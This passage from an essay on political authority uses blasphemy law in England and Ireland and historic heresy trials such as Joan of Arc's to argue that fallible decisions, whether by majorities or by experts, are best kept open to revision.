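Judges created the offence of blasphemy and upheld it, and elected politicians abolished it, so this history doesn't fit the picture of judges protecting dissenters from an intolerant legislature. The ten jurors who convicted Lemon may have expressed what much of the public felt, though Devlin's jury test would have required all twelve to agree. But the public did not vote on blasphemy in either 1977 or 2008.

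### Ireland's referendum

In 1937, about 57% of Irish voters in a plebiscite approved a new constitution, which stated that publishing blasphemous matter was an offence. They were voting on the whole document, so the result doesn't show how many of them cared about that clause. But once the clause was in the constitution, parliament could not abolish the offence through ordinary legislation.

The clause did not define blasphemy. In 1999 the Irish Supreme Court refused to allow a prosecution over a newspaper cartoon, because it was impossible to say what the offence consisted of. Ten years later the Irish parliament defined the offence and set a fine of up to €25,000. The definition covered material that was grossly abusive or insulting about things any religion held sacred, if it outraged "a substantial number" of that religion's followers and the publisher intended to cause outrage.

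So whether someone had committed a crime depended partly on how many people were angry, which gave believers a reason to be as outraged as possible. In 2017 the police investigated a complaint about the actor Stephen Fry, who had said on television that a God who made a world with so much suffering would be "utterly evil". They reportedly dropped the case because they couldn't find enough outraged people.

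In October 2018 nearly 65% of those who voted chose to remove the offence of blasphemy from the Irish constitution. Turnout was about 44%, so the winning side made up only about 28% of registered voters. That is enough under the authority claim, because those who stayed at home had the same chance to decide as everyone else. But the result is much weaker as evidence of what most Irish people thought about blasphemy.

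A constitution can therefore protect an offence from majorities just as it can protect a right. If Ireland's parliament could have repealed the clause by an ordinary vote, the offence might have disappeared sooner. Whether this protection is good depends on what it protects, and people have to decide that too.

### Who else could judge

The persecutors of heretics did not usually claim authority from numbers, so the burnings don't show that wiser people should have the last word instead of majorities. Augustine relied on God's promises to the Church, and Aquinas on the Church's power to settle doctrine. Medieval popes told inquisitors to consult trained lawyers and theologians before passing sentence. Geneva's council asked the governments and ministers of four other Swiss Protestant cities about Michael Servetus, and all of them condemned him.

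The trial of Joan of Arc in 1431 had even more expert support. Dozens of theologians and lawyers advised the bishop who led it, and he sent the charges to the University of Paris, the most respected centre of theology in Europe, which condemned her. The bishop was an ally of the English, who wanted her dead, so politics may explain much of the verdict, but the experts gave it their authority.

The heresy case is stronger evidence against experts than against majorities, because historians can read the learned opinions in favour of burning heretics but have to infer what most people in medieval towns thought. Today's judges and philosophers may be more reliable than the theologians of Paris, but anyone who says so must explain the old experts' mistakes in a way that doesn't apply to the new ones, just as defenders of present majorities must do for past majorities. Letting each person's conscience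 have the last word is no safer, as the followers of Jan van Leiden found in Münster.

Somebody has to decide, and whoever does may be wrong, so it matters a great deal whether others can correct the decision. A decision can be binding for now and still be open to revision. When the Supreme Court upheld compulsory flag salutes in 1940, schools could lawfully expel children who refused. But lawyers could bring another case, and critics could attack the ruling in print. Three years later Justices Black and William Douglas, who had voted with the majority, wrote that they had been wrong.

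The Church's law of heresy, by contrast, made it a crime to treat a settled question as open, since Aquinas counted only obstinate people as heretics.

Majorities can also stop a question from being reopened, by banning arguments against their decisions or by taking the vote away from their opponents. A majority that admits it may be wrong has its own reason not to do this because, as John Stuart Mill argued, it would lose the means of discovering its mistakes. This supports protecting free speech and the right to vote from a bare majority, even if judges are no wiser than voters.

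These protections can themselves remain open to revision. People can argue freely against free speech, and a constitution can allow changes through a slow procedure. People can also keep disagreeing about what the protections cover, such as whether they cover a poem about a centurion.

Revising a decision doesn't help everyone it has already harmed. In 1456 a court acting with the pope's authority annulled the verdict against Joan of Arc, twenty-five years after the English had burned her. Repealing a blasphemy law doesn't undo the floggings carried out under it. So the harder a punishment is to undo, the stronger the case for not letting a majority, or anyone else, impose it.

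The doctor in the imaginary town leaves the man in his cell because she can speak against the flogging at the next assembly. If the nine hundred vote to flog anyone who speaks against it, she loses her best reason for leaving him there.
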